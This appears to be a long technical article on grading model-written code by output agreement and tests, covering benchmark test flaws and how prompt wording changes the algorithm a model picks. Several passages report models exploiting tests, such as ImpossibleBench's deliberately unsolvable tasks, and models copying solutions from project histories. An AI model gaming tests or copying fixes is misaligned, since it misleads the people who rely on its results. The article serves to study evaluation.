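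They also derive two limits on what can go wrong by chance. The first concerns the sample of programs. Let C be the share of all the programs the model might write that belong to a given group. If C is below the threshold, the probability that the group still reaches it in a sample of n programs is at most

$$e^{-n D(\tau \| C)}, \qquad D(\tau \| C) = \tau \ln\frac{\tau}{C} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}$$

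For a true share of 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 and 100 programs, this is about 1 in 6,000.

The second concerns the test inputs. If two programs differ on a fraction δ of the inputs, the probability that m random tests all miss the difference is

$$(1-\delta)^m$$

For a difference that affects 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time and 500 tests miss it 0.7% of the time. Inputs written by a language model are not a random sample, so real tests may miss it more or less often. For the loop and the formula, δ is 0, so the expression equals 1 for every m.

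### When wrong programs agree

Neither limit covers a group that is large and wrong. If the task is to "add the numbers up to n" and 70% of a model's programs leave out n itself, the wrong group's true share is 0.7. Sampling more programs only makes the estimate of 0.7 more precise.

Ravuri and Amarasinghe inspected the problems on which the largest group was wrong. In some cases, the model had overlooked a condition in the problem, and many of the resulting programs agreed with each other. In others, it had chosen an unsuitable algorithm, such as always taking the option that looks best at the moment on a problem where this fails. Similar errors occurred on HumanEval, an easier set of Python tasks, where four wrong answers passed the threshold. The researchers traced all four to misunderstandings of the task, and the errors disappeared when they added a clarifying sentence to each description.

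The most common failure on LiveCodeBench was a difference of method. On 52 of the 219 problems, the approach was valid but too slow to finish the benchmark's tests in time. The procedure is not designed to catch this, because it puts a slow program and a fast one in the same group if they return the same outputs, and its last step may return either. Jiang and colleagues' own selection procedure returns the shortest program in the winning group, which doesn't prevent the problem because the shorter method can be slower. For example, a program that computes Fibonacci numbers (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, each the sum of the previous two) by calling itself twice to get the previous two numbers is very short, but it repeats so much work that its running time grows exponentially.

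Engineers who run independently written programs side by side met the problem of shared errors long before language models. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs and found that their failures were not independent. Eckhardt and Lee offered an explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. For two programs chosen independently,

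$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(x)^2] = (E[\theta(x)])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(x))$$

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Suppose no program fails on the easy half of the inputs and each has a 20% chance of failing on the hard half. A single program fails 10% of the time, so independent failures would coincide 1% of the time. In fact both programs fail on 4% of the hard inputs, which is 2% of all inputs.

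Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied this analysis to programs that 14 language models wrote for three contest problems. Pairing two programs, so that the pair fails only if both do, could improve reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources. But the gains depended on the problem, the programming language and the model settings, and the researchers conclude that language models do not remove the old problem of correlated failures. Their analysis counts two programs as failing together even if they return different wrong answers. Wrong programs can mislead a vote only if they return the same answer, so these results do not directly measure the risk of selecting a wrong program by agreement.

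Poor test inputs can produce false agreement too. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the inputs miss a boundary case, a large group of wrong programs can look the same as the correct ones. When they compared several sources of inputs, the choice of source changed the share of tasks solved by up to 11.3 percentage points, while the choice among three voting rules changed it by at most 1.4. The best inputs came from a language model that first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then wrote examples of each. Other researchers search directly for inputs on which two programs give different outputs, but such inputs exist only if the programs compute different functions.

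### Symbolic execution

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, group programs by functional equivalence, which they check with *symbolic execution* rather than a fixed list of tests. Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol such as n in place of a number. At each branch, the tool records the condition for taking it, such as n > 0, along with expressions for the variables. It can then look for an input that satisfies the conditions and makes two programs behave differently.

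In Sharma and David's experiments, a tool searched for an input on which two programs behave differently, and they put the programs in the same group if it found none within ten seconds. The loop and the formula would therefore share a group, as they do under ordinary testing. Ravuri and Amarasinghe object that the technique compares the exact sequence of states that each program passes through, so that replacing recursion with a loop would put a program in a new group. Sharma and David's definition can be read that way because it mentions all the variables along a path, and the technique would then be closer to a comparison of methods than it was in their experiments.

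The time limit also means programs can share a group because they are hard to analyse. The grouping algorithm enforces transitivity, so if the search runs out of time on A and B, and again on B and C, then A and C end up in the same group even if the search has found an input on which they differ.

Sharma and David use the groups to estimate how uncertain a model is. If p(c) is the total probability of the programs in group c, their uncertainty score is

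$$H = -\sum_c \log p(c)$$

They sampled five programs per task and, in one version, gave each a probability of 1/5. Using base-10 logarithms, the score is 0 if all five programs are in one group, 0.62 if they split three to two, and 3.5 if each is in its own group. On the easy LiveCodeBench tasks, the correlation between this score and the share of tests passed was −0.51 for GPT-3.5 and −0.31 for CodeGen, a smaller model. So disagreement was a sign of errors, though a weak one for CodeGen.

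They then had GPT-3.5 abstain when the score was too high. This version of the rule classified answers as acceptable or unacceptable with 77.8% accuracy and rejected acceptable answers in 20.3% of cases. They report that it accepted unacceptable answers in 0.01% of cases, but that cannot be right as a percentage of tasks, because one error among the 831 LiveCodeBench tasks would be 0.12%. The other two figures suggest a rate of 1% or 2%.

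### Behaviour under the name of algorithm

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, go further and describe agreement in outputs as agreement in algorithm. They argue that a model should aim for the underlying algorithm instead of a particular piece of code, and that selection therefore needs an "algorithmic granularity that groups equally behaving codes". In their theory, the loop and the formula are two implementations of one algorithm. Grouping programs by behavior alone is the loosest of the relations Yanofsky considered. This does no harm to a theory about finding correct programs, but a reader who took "algorithm" in its ordinary sense would wrongly expect all the programs in a group to use the same method.

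Their main result is about near-matches. Identical output vectors are a strict requirement, and *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) calls it brittle because valid solutions may differ on a single edge case. *CoSPlay* (2026) loosens it by treating a crash as missing evidence instead of as a different output. Menet and colleagues use a graded similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}^s = (\text{expected share of tests on which the outputs match})^s$$

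As s grows, every similarity below 1 shrinks towards 0, and only full agreement still counts.

They prove that the graded version with s = 1 is less noisy than the strict one. Suppose two programs agree on half of all possible tests and are compared on ten tests chosen at random. The share that match will usually be near one half. The chance that all ten match is 1 in 1,024, so the strict version almost always returns 0, as it would for two programs that never agree. In their experiments, graded scores generally picked correct programs more often. With the model GPT-OSS-120B on a set of quantum-programming tasks, a rule that combines agreement between programs with the share of tests passed solved 54.1% of tasks in its graded form and 51.3% in its strict form. When the rule used agreement alone, the strict form did slightly better, with 47.7% against 47.1%.

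A graded similarity score does not measure method either. On the tests n = 0 to 9, the loop scores 1 against the formula and 0.6 against the table of stored answers. It scores only 0.1 against the loop that stops one step early, although the two loops share almost all their steps.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell if two programs are equivalent. It has 2,400 pairs in six categories, one of which covers different algorithms for the same contest problem. In their example, one program computes Fibonacci numbers by recursion and the other uses a loop, and the correct answer is "equivalent". The labels in this category come from the contest's tests. Two accepted programs count as equivalent, while an accepted and a rejected program count as inequivalent. Li and colleagues warn that some faulty programs may have passed because the contest tests were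 weak.

The best of the 17 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, answered 84.2% of the pairs in this category correctly. A high score shows that a model can recognize when different code computes the same function, but not that it can tell whether two programs use the same method, because "equivalent" is the right answer whether or not two accepted programs share an algorithm.

Models also made the opposite mistake of taking a difference in structure for a difference in output. Another category contains programs for graphics processors that a compiler has heavily rearranged without changing their results. In that category, o3-mini recognized only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 90.5% of the inequivalent ones. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

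One EquiBench category defines equivalence more strictly. Each pair consists of a C program and a copy with some code automatically deleted, and the two count as equivalent only if their variables and memory match at every corresponding point during the run. This definition works because the copy keeps most of the original's lines, which makes the corresponding points clear. It could not be applied to the loop and the formula, because the formula has no point that corresponds to the loop's second or third pass.

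## Code benchmarks graded by tests

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a way of marking the answers, usually tests. Researchers give a language model the description of a task, run the program it writes on a list of inputs, and compare the results with the expected ones. The program passes only if it gets every result right without crashing or timing out. This is an output-equality check in which a list of expected results takes the place of the second program.

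Each HumanEval task asks for one short Python function. SWE-bench tasks are much larger and come from real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to that code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two groups of tests. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to catch patches that break something else. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for unclear issues and unfair tests.

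### From programs to a score

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many benchmarks therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes. Chen and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, have the model write n programs for a task, count the m programs that pass, and estimate

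$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. If a model writes ten programs and three pass, the estimate is 0.30 for k = 1, 1 − 21/45 (0.53) for k = 2, and 0.92 for k = 5. A benchmark's overall score is the average of the estimates for its tasks.

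The formula averages over every pair that could be picked from the ten programs. Each pair is a fair sample of two, so the estimate is correct on average. Simply using the observed pass rate of 0.3 to calculate 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 gives answers that are too low on average.

The only thing the pass@1 formula uses about the programs is how many passed. Suppose the three passing programs are the loop, the formula and the table of stored answers, graded with the original six tests. The model's pass@1 is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if all three were copies of the loop.

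A pass@k score that rises with k does not show that a model uses varied methods. For example, a model that always writes the same loop but gets the end of the range wrong 70% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.3 and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, has three. In 2023, the EvalPlus project generated more tests by varying existing inputs. Pass rates fell by 15% with 80 times as many tests, according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

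Ma and colleagues wanted to measure the tests themselves. They collected 1,840 programming-contest problems, each with about 37 wrong programs that contestants had submitted, and called the collection TCGBench. They score a set of tests in two ways:

- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong programs that fail at least one test.
- The *verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which every known wrong program fails.

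On the problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests per problem caught 82.85% of the wrong programs, but caught all of them on only 21.89% of the problems. Ma and colleagues then had a language model study correct programs, along with failed attempts and their corrected versions, and write scripts that generate inputs aimed at likely mistakes. Fifty of these tests caught 93.81% of the wrong programs, but at least one known wrong program still passed on more than half of the problems.

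Adding random tests helps less and less. The formula (1 − δ)^m for the chance that m tests all miss a difference assumes that the tests are independent. In practice, tests often catch the same mistakes. If each test catches a wrong program with probability p, and the correlation between tests is ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that n tests are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

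independent ones, so that the detection rate levels off near 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, 100 tests are worth about 17 independent ones, no number of tests is worth more than 20, and the detection rate stays below 0.88. This is only an approximation. For a single wrong program and independently drawn inputs, the chance of catching it keeps rising towards 1 as long as the generator can produce an input on which it fails. The levelling-off in their experiments probably comes from mistakes that show only on inputs a random generator hardly ever produces.

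Weak tests affect benchmarks that people use to compare current models. Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench and submitted them to LeetCode, a practice site with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

How much a pass can be trusted also depends on which model wrote the program. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures the *precision* of a set of tests, which is the share of passing programs that are correct. On hard contest problems, the existing TACO tests had a precision of 63% for programs by GPT-4o, but only 18% for programs by a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The small model wrote few correct programs, so most of its passing programs were wrong ones that the tests failed to catch. New tests made with the paper's method raised these figures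 to 82% and 56%.

Much of the improvement came from catching slow programs. Among the wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by three language models failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node to the root of a tree, a network that branches out from that root. One method walks the whole path between each node and the root. Another works outwards from the root, adding one link to the distance of the previous node each time. On a random tree the paths are short, so both methods finish quickly. On a chain of 100,000 nodes, the first method takes about 5 billion steps and the second about 100,000.

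A time limit gives some information about method. A long chain as input, with a limit of a few seconds, would rule out the first method for most programs. But the limit only separates slow methods from fast ones. Mergesort and heapsort would both finish in time, as would any other two reasonably quick methods.

Test quality also matters for training, because developers often reward a model for each program that passes. He and colleagues trained the same small model on the same problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. On 105 other problems, the model's pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with theirs. Pass@1 changed by no more than three percentage points, which could easily be chance on so few problems.

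One weakness of SWE-bench is that it marks a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on passing SWE-bench Verified patches from three tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then looked for errors that none of the projects' tests catch. They gave a language model a generated patch and the developers' own fix, and asked for tests that pass with one and fail with the other. This worked for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library, which wrongly rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the generated patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off.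 Both changes fix the reported problem, but the generated patch also lets users create a point that does have an imaginary coordinate.

A difference from the developers' fix isn't always an error, since an issue may not specify every behaviour. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four correct, and could not decide on the other 51. These results and the failures on the projects' own tests suggest that about 11% of passing patches were wrong and that the tools' scores were about 6 percentage points too high.

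Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, deal with the unsettled cases by separating what a task asks for from what its reference solution happens to do. They assume that three sets of behaviour lie one inside another:

$$\text{tested} \subseteq \text{required} \subseteq \text{done by the reference solution}$$

A program that passes the benchmark's tests can break a requirement only where those tests don't check it. To find such violations, a language model lists the task's requirements and writes a test for any that the program seems to violate. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the program fails it. A second model then rejects tests for anything the task does not require.

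Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing runs by recent frontier models on five benchmarks and found violations in 1,545 (34.4%). Counting these runs as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The violation rate is far above Wang and colleagues' 11%, but the tasks and models were different, and the search was more thorough. The rate also depends on how strictly a language model reads a task description, since models proposed and confirmed the violations.

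### Tests that reject correct programs

Yao and colleagues assume that tests check only what the task requires. On many tasks this is false. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tests rejected correct patches. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

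- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they insisted on particular details of the implementation.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for features the task did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found hard, so these percentages do not describe the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have serious flaws.

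One narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue asks that a diagram show the types programmers declared for their variables. The developers' fix happened to include a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A patch without a function of that name fails before any test can run, even if it produces the right diagram.

This kind of test checks for a specific name as well as correct outputs. A patch could define `get_annotation` and implement it in any way that gives the right results. A narrow test can therefore reject a correct program because it differs from the reference, but passing the test doesn't show that a program uses the reference's method.

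Models trained on the original fix are also more likely to pass narrow tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter that the issue did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter's name and the software version that introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of SWE-bench Verified. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports a separate audit of all the tasks, which found 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, some because the tests require the exact class names used in the original code.

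The most detailed count comes from Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, who reviewed all 731 public tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them:

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|
| The grading software or its environment decides the result | 247 |
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 141 |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 34 |
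| The instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 |
| Other | 21 |

The 247 in the first row include many small repairs, such as running only the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite, so the total of 480 overstates how many tasks gave wrong grades. But most of the defects could make a correct patch fail. In one task, the model had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions said to use the folder name if an application's name was unreadable. The folder was named `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. None of the systems Dan and colleagues tried on the old version solved this task. After they added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems they tested solved it.

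In the repaired benchmark, the instructions must state every behaviour that the tests check, but not how the reference solution produces it. The repaired benchmark also excludes tasks whose tests depended on how the developers happened to write the code. The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Many of the failures on the old version therefore came from faults in the tasks rather than from the models.

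### Programs fitted to the tests

The table of stored answers is a simple, extreme example of a program fitted to its tests. Allamanis and Yin (2025) also mention it in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*.

On an ordinary task, a pass doesn't show whether a program solves the problem or only satisfies the tests, so researchers have to read the code or write new tests to find out. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this by altering tasks so that any program that solves the stated problem fails the tests. The pass rate therefore measures how often a model exploits the tests. Frontier models frequently passed these tasks, and stronger models generally did so more often.

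In this unusual design, a pass is evidence about method, because no program that does what the task says can pass. But the rate comes from tasks where exploiting the tests is the only way to pass, so it probably overstates how often a model exploits them when it could solve the problem instead. Yao and colleagues' 34.4% comes from ordinary tasks, but it includes both programs fitted to the tests and programs in which the model merely overlooked a requirement.

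Better tests can expose a program fitted to the existing tests, because it gives wrong outputs for some inputs. A copy of the developers' fix is correct, so it passes however good the tests are. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

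### Searching for inputs that separate two programs

Instead of relying on a fixed list of tests, one can search for an input on which two programs differ. Allamanis and Yin's method, ProbeGen, has a language model do the searching:

1. The model reads the source code of both programs.
2. It writes inputs on which they might differ. It does not have to predict the correct outputs, which makes this easier than writing tests.
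3. The software runs both programs on these inputs.
4. If the outputs match, the model sees them and tries again.
5. If they differ, a second prompt asks a model whether the difference matters for the task.

Reading the code is a large advantage. Anyone who sees that the table's entries stop at 5 will try n = 6.

The last step is necessary because many differences are unimportant. Two programs may return the same positions in different orders when the task doesn't specify an order, or may handle a negative number of students differently.

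Allamanis and Yin had several models generate about 10,000 programs for the tasks in LBPP, a Python benchmark, and compared each with the benchmark's reference solution. ProbeGen found differences from the reference in 24.3% of the programs that passed the tests. When two of the researchers checked a sample of these differences, they agreed that 77.1% mattered, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. This is not an error rate for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately encouraged mistakes by telling the models to write as, for example, a "tired" or "incompetent" programmer.

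ProbeGen also misses differences. It was limited to 21 calls to the language model per comparison. Of the programs that could be run with both ProbeGen and the benchmark's tests, 5.9% failed the tests even though ProbeGen found no difference. Allamanis and Yin recommend using ProbeGen only on programs that have already passed any available tests, since running tests takes far less compute.

In *differential fuzzing*, researchers run two programs on thousands of varied inputs generated by a program called a fuzzer and compare the outputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used it in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to check *refactorings*, rewrites that should improve a program without changing what it does. They asked six language models to make 364 programs faster and, separately, simpler. After removing rewrites that failed to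 compile or ran out of time, they ran each of the remaining 3,538 on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs, depending on the dataset, and counted it as different from the original if any output differed.

Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites behaved differently from the original. The best was GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so current ones may do better. The comparison with existing tests is less likely to be out of date, since the same benchmarks are still in use:

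| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Rewrites that differed | Of these, passed all existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |

APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a slightly larger share of the differences. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the APPS tests are redundant. The APPS programs are also longer, which may make the differences harder to find.

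Both methods try more inputs, so they can catch more differences in output, but they still don't show whether two programs use the same procedure. Allamanis and Yin's definition excludes probes that inspect a program's internals or measure properties such as memory use. Dristi and Dwyer's prompts told the models to return the original program if they could not improve it safely. If one model returned a slow sorting program unchanged and another replaced it with a correct mergesort, both results would get a verdict of "equivalent".

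### When outcomes are enough

Some benchmark designers consider it a virtue that tests do not check the method. Bercovich (2026) argues in *Good Benchmarks* that tests "should verify outcomes, not implementations", drawing on the development and review of hundreds of tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. A task can have several good solutions, and if its author thinks of only one and builds the tests from it, the tests will reject the others. For instance, a task should not require someone to edit a file with Emacs when another editor would do. Bercovich allows restrictions on method only to prevent cheating.

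He also suggests a way to check whether the tests are fair. The author temporarily adds hints to the instructions, including the name of the method, and sees whether an agent can pass. If it passes, the hard part was choosing the approach. If it still fails, the tests may be at fault.

The Pylint task is a good argument for Bercovich's rule, because requiring a function called `get_annotation` made the grades less accurate and revealed nothing useful about how the patches worked. The rule also covers speed and memory use, since they are outcomes too. Someone who wants the formula because it is fast can set a time limit without mentioning formulas.

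Grading by tests works less well when the method is part of the request, as in a programming exercise or a request for mergesort specifically. The grader then has to examine the code or a record of its execution, which brings back the risk of rejecting a valid program because it looks unfamiliar.

People who maintain code also care about more than its outputs. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches by AI models for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

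The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when graded by the benchmark.

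The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or because they broke other code. More thorough tests could catch many of these. The maintainers also rejected working patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions, which no test of outputs would detect. The study has no figure for how often the choice of algorithm was the problem.

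METR warns against treating the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

A test score is good evidence about outcomes if the tests are good, but it is misleading as evidence about method. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a set of sorting tasks. They might use the same algorithms throughout, or one might always write insertion sort while the other always writes mergesort. If one improves to 90%, it might have learned a better algorithm, or it might make fewer mistakes with the old one. A model can also switch algorithms when somebody rewords the prompt, without its score changing.

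## Prompts that change the algorithm while the tests still pass

A prompt to a coding assistant usually contains details besides the task, such as the project's name, a remark about who will run the program, or an instruction to act as a senior engineer. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) tested whether such details change a model's choice of algorithm when the task stays the same.

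The researchers used 11 tasks, each with several valid algorithms. Eight are textbook problems, such as computing Fibonacci numbers or finding a word in a text. The other three are closer to everyday work, such as limiting how many requests a user can send in a given time. They kept each task's description fixed and added one short *cue*, such as "Performance Critical: Execution speed is the top priority." They sorted the cues into channels. The constraint channel, for example, has cues for time, space, readability and correctness, plus a baseline prompt with no cue.

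The experiment produced 46,535 programs from 15 model configurations, and 91.7% of the programs passed their tests. Five configurations were models accessed over the internet, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each wrote five programs per prompt. The other ten, some of which were compressed versions of the same model, each wrote one. Each combination of cue and task therefore usually has 35 programs, not counting extra runs with more randomness.

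### Three ways to list a tree

One task is to list the values in a binary tree, in which each node holds a value and has up to two branches. The program must list everything in the left branch, then the node itself, then everything in the right branch. If 2 is at the top, with 1 on its left and 3 on its right, the answer is [1, 2, 3]. Here are two ways to do it:

```
def recursive(node):
    if node is None:
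        return []
    return recursive(node.left) + [node.val] + recursive(node.right)

def with_stack(node):
    result, stack = [], []
    while stack or node:
        while node:
            stack.append(node)
            node = node.left
        node = stack.pop()
        result.append(node.val)
        node = node.right
    return result
```

The first function calls itself on each branch. The second keeps its own list of nodes to come back to, called a stack. A third method, Morris traversal, needs no stack. Before entering a left branch, it temporarily links the last node of that branch back to the current node. After finishing the branch, it follows the link back and removes it. All three return the same list for any tree, as long as the computer has enough memory.

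The constraint cues had a large effect on which method the models used:

| Cue | Recursion | Explicit stack | Morris traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| None | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Correctness | 31% | 69% | 0% |
| Time | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Space | 0% | 34% | 66% |

All 175 programs in this table passed their tests.

Narula and colleagues define the *steering effect* as the change in an algorithm family's share between two cues. If P(a | c) is the share of programs from family a under cue c, the effect is

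$$\Delta = P(a \mid c) - P(a \mid c')$$

For recursion, the effect of "readability" compared with "space" is 89 percentage points.

Morris traversal is a sensible response to the space cue, which specifies that the program will run on devices with very little memory. A good programmer might make the same choice, so it is hard to call this particular result a lottery. But the result does show that a model can change its method completely without any change in its test score.

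Prompts also changed the algorithm on HumanEval. Narula and colleagues tried three prompts on four tasks with three models, and the algorithm shifted in 5 of the 12 combinations of task and model. When asked to list the prime numbers below n with a cue for performance, Claude used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out the multiples of each prime, in all five runs. With a cue for readability, it used trial division, which checks each number for divisors, in all five. Its pass@1 was 1.0 with both cues.

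### Reading the family from the syntax tree

There were too many programs to sort by hand (46,535), so Narula and colleagues wrote a classifier that examines each program's syntax tree. It checks features such as whether a function calls itself, how loops are nested, and which data structures and imported libraries the program uses. Each feature adds to a confidence score for one of the task's algorithm families. If no family reaches 0.3, the classifier labels the program "unknown".

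This works well for tree traversal because the families look very different in code. A function that calls itself on both branches is easy to tell from a loop that adds nodes to a list and removes them. Telling two families apart is harder when they share most of their structure. In a check of 100 programs, agreement with the classifier was 87% overall, about 95% on tree traversal and 82% on programs that evaluate arithmetic expressions. In a second check, GPT-4o labelled 110 programs. Its labels matched the classifier's in 80 cases, and in another 17 both labels were right but one was more specific.

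The classifier could not assign 5.2% of the programs to a family, and the family shares exclude them. For the model Devstral, the figure was 20.7%, so its shares are less reliable. This does not undermine the tree result, because every program in that table received a label and an error rate of 5% could not explain a change from 0% to 89%. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the overall share of unknown programs to 22.9% but left the 89-point effect unchanged.

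### How much of the effect is chance

To summarise the whole experiment, Narula and colleagues took each combination of model, task and channel and found the largest gap in any family's share between any two cues:

$$\max_{a,\,c,\,c'} \; |P(a \mid c) - P(a \mid c')|$$

They report this for the five models that wrote five programs per prompt. Over all channels, the gap had a mean of 50.0 points and a median of 40. They also compared channels whose cues could reasonably affect the choice of algorithm with channels whose cues should not matter:

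| Channels | Mean gap | Median gap | Gaps above 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful (constraints, personas, project type, imported libraries) | 67.2 | 100 | 77.7% |
| Irrelevant (team names, project names, colours, random identifiers) | 26.1 | 0 | 48.2% |

Chance inflates these gaps because they compare the two most extreme cues, and each share comes from only five programs. If every program had a 50% chance of using recursion regardless of the cue, the largest gap among ten cues with five programs each would average about 66 percentage points. If the model's most common algorithm had a 90% chance of appearing in each program, the average would still be about 33 points.

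The 15-point threshold doesn't exclude much random variation, since one odd run out of five moves a share by 20 points. The irrelevant channels have nine or ten prompts each, so a combination involves 45 or 50 runs. If a model departed from its usual algorithm at random in 2% of runs, about 60% of combinations would pass the threshold. The 48.2% in the table is therefore weak evidence that team names and colours affect the algorithm. A fairer comparison would be to send the same prompt in ten batches of five, treat the batches as ten different cues, and measure the gaps between them.

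Labelling errors also matter more in these small groups. Narula and colleagues estimate that such errors add an uncertainty of about 5.7 points for groups of 35 programs, well below the median gap of 40. For groups of five, the same formula gives about 15 points.

The programs varied randomly even though the researchers had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0. At that setting, a model should always pick the most probable word and write the same program every time, but five runs of the same prompt produced more than one known algorithm family 16.5% of the time.

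Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this kind of variation to how busy the server is. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the program depends on that word.

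The GPT-5 runs that the study labels as temperature 0 probably used OpenAI's default setting, which is more random, and this may be a simpler explanation for why GPT-5 varied. According to Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI applications, OpenAI rejects any temperature setting for the original GPT-5.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the results with meaningful cues. These channels have only five or six prompts each. With five prompts, if the cue had no effect and the model picked between two algorithms by coin toss, a 100-point gap would appear only about 2% of the time, but at least half of the observed gaps were that large.

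Narula and colleagues also repeated six combinations of task and cue 20 times each with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. For each combination, each model used the same algorithm all 20 times. On the tree task, both models always used recursion under the "readability" cue and Morris traversal under the "space" cue. This rules out a fluke of five runs, but 20 runs of one prompt still provide little evidence about other wordings of the same cue.

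One of the repeated results contradicts the main experiment. In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote five Fibonacci programs in the role of a computer science professor. They used three different algorithms, none of which was the usual one that keeps only the last two numbers. In the repeat, all 20 programs used that algorithm. Under the "junior developer" persona, GPT-4o used it in both experiments, so the steering effect fell from 100 points to zero. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have changed the model between the experiments.

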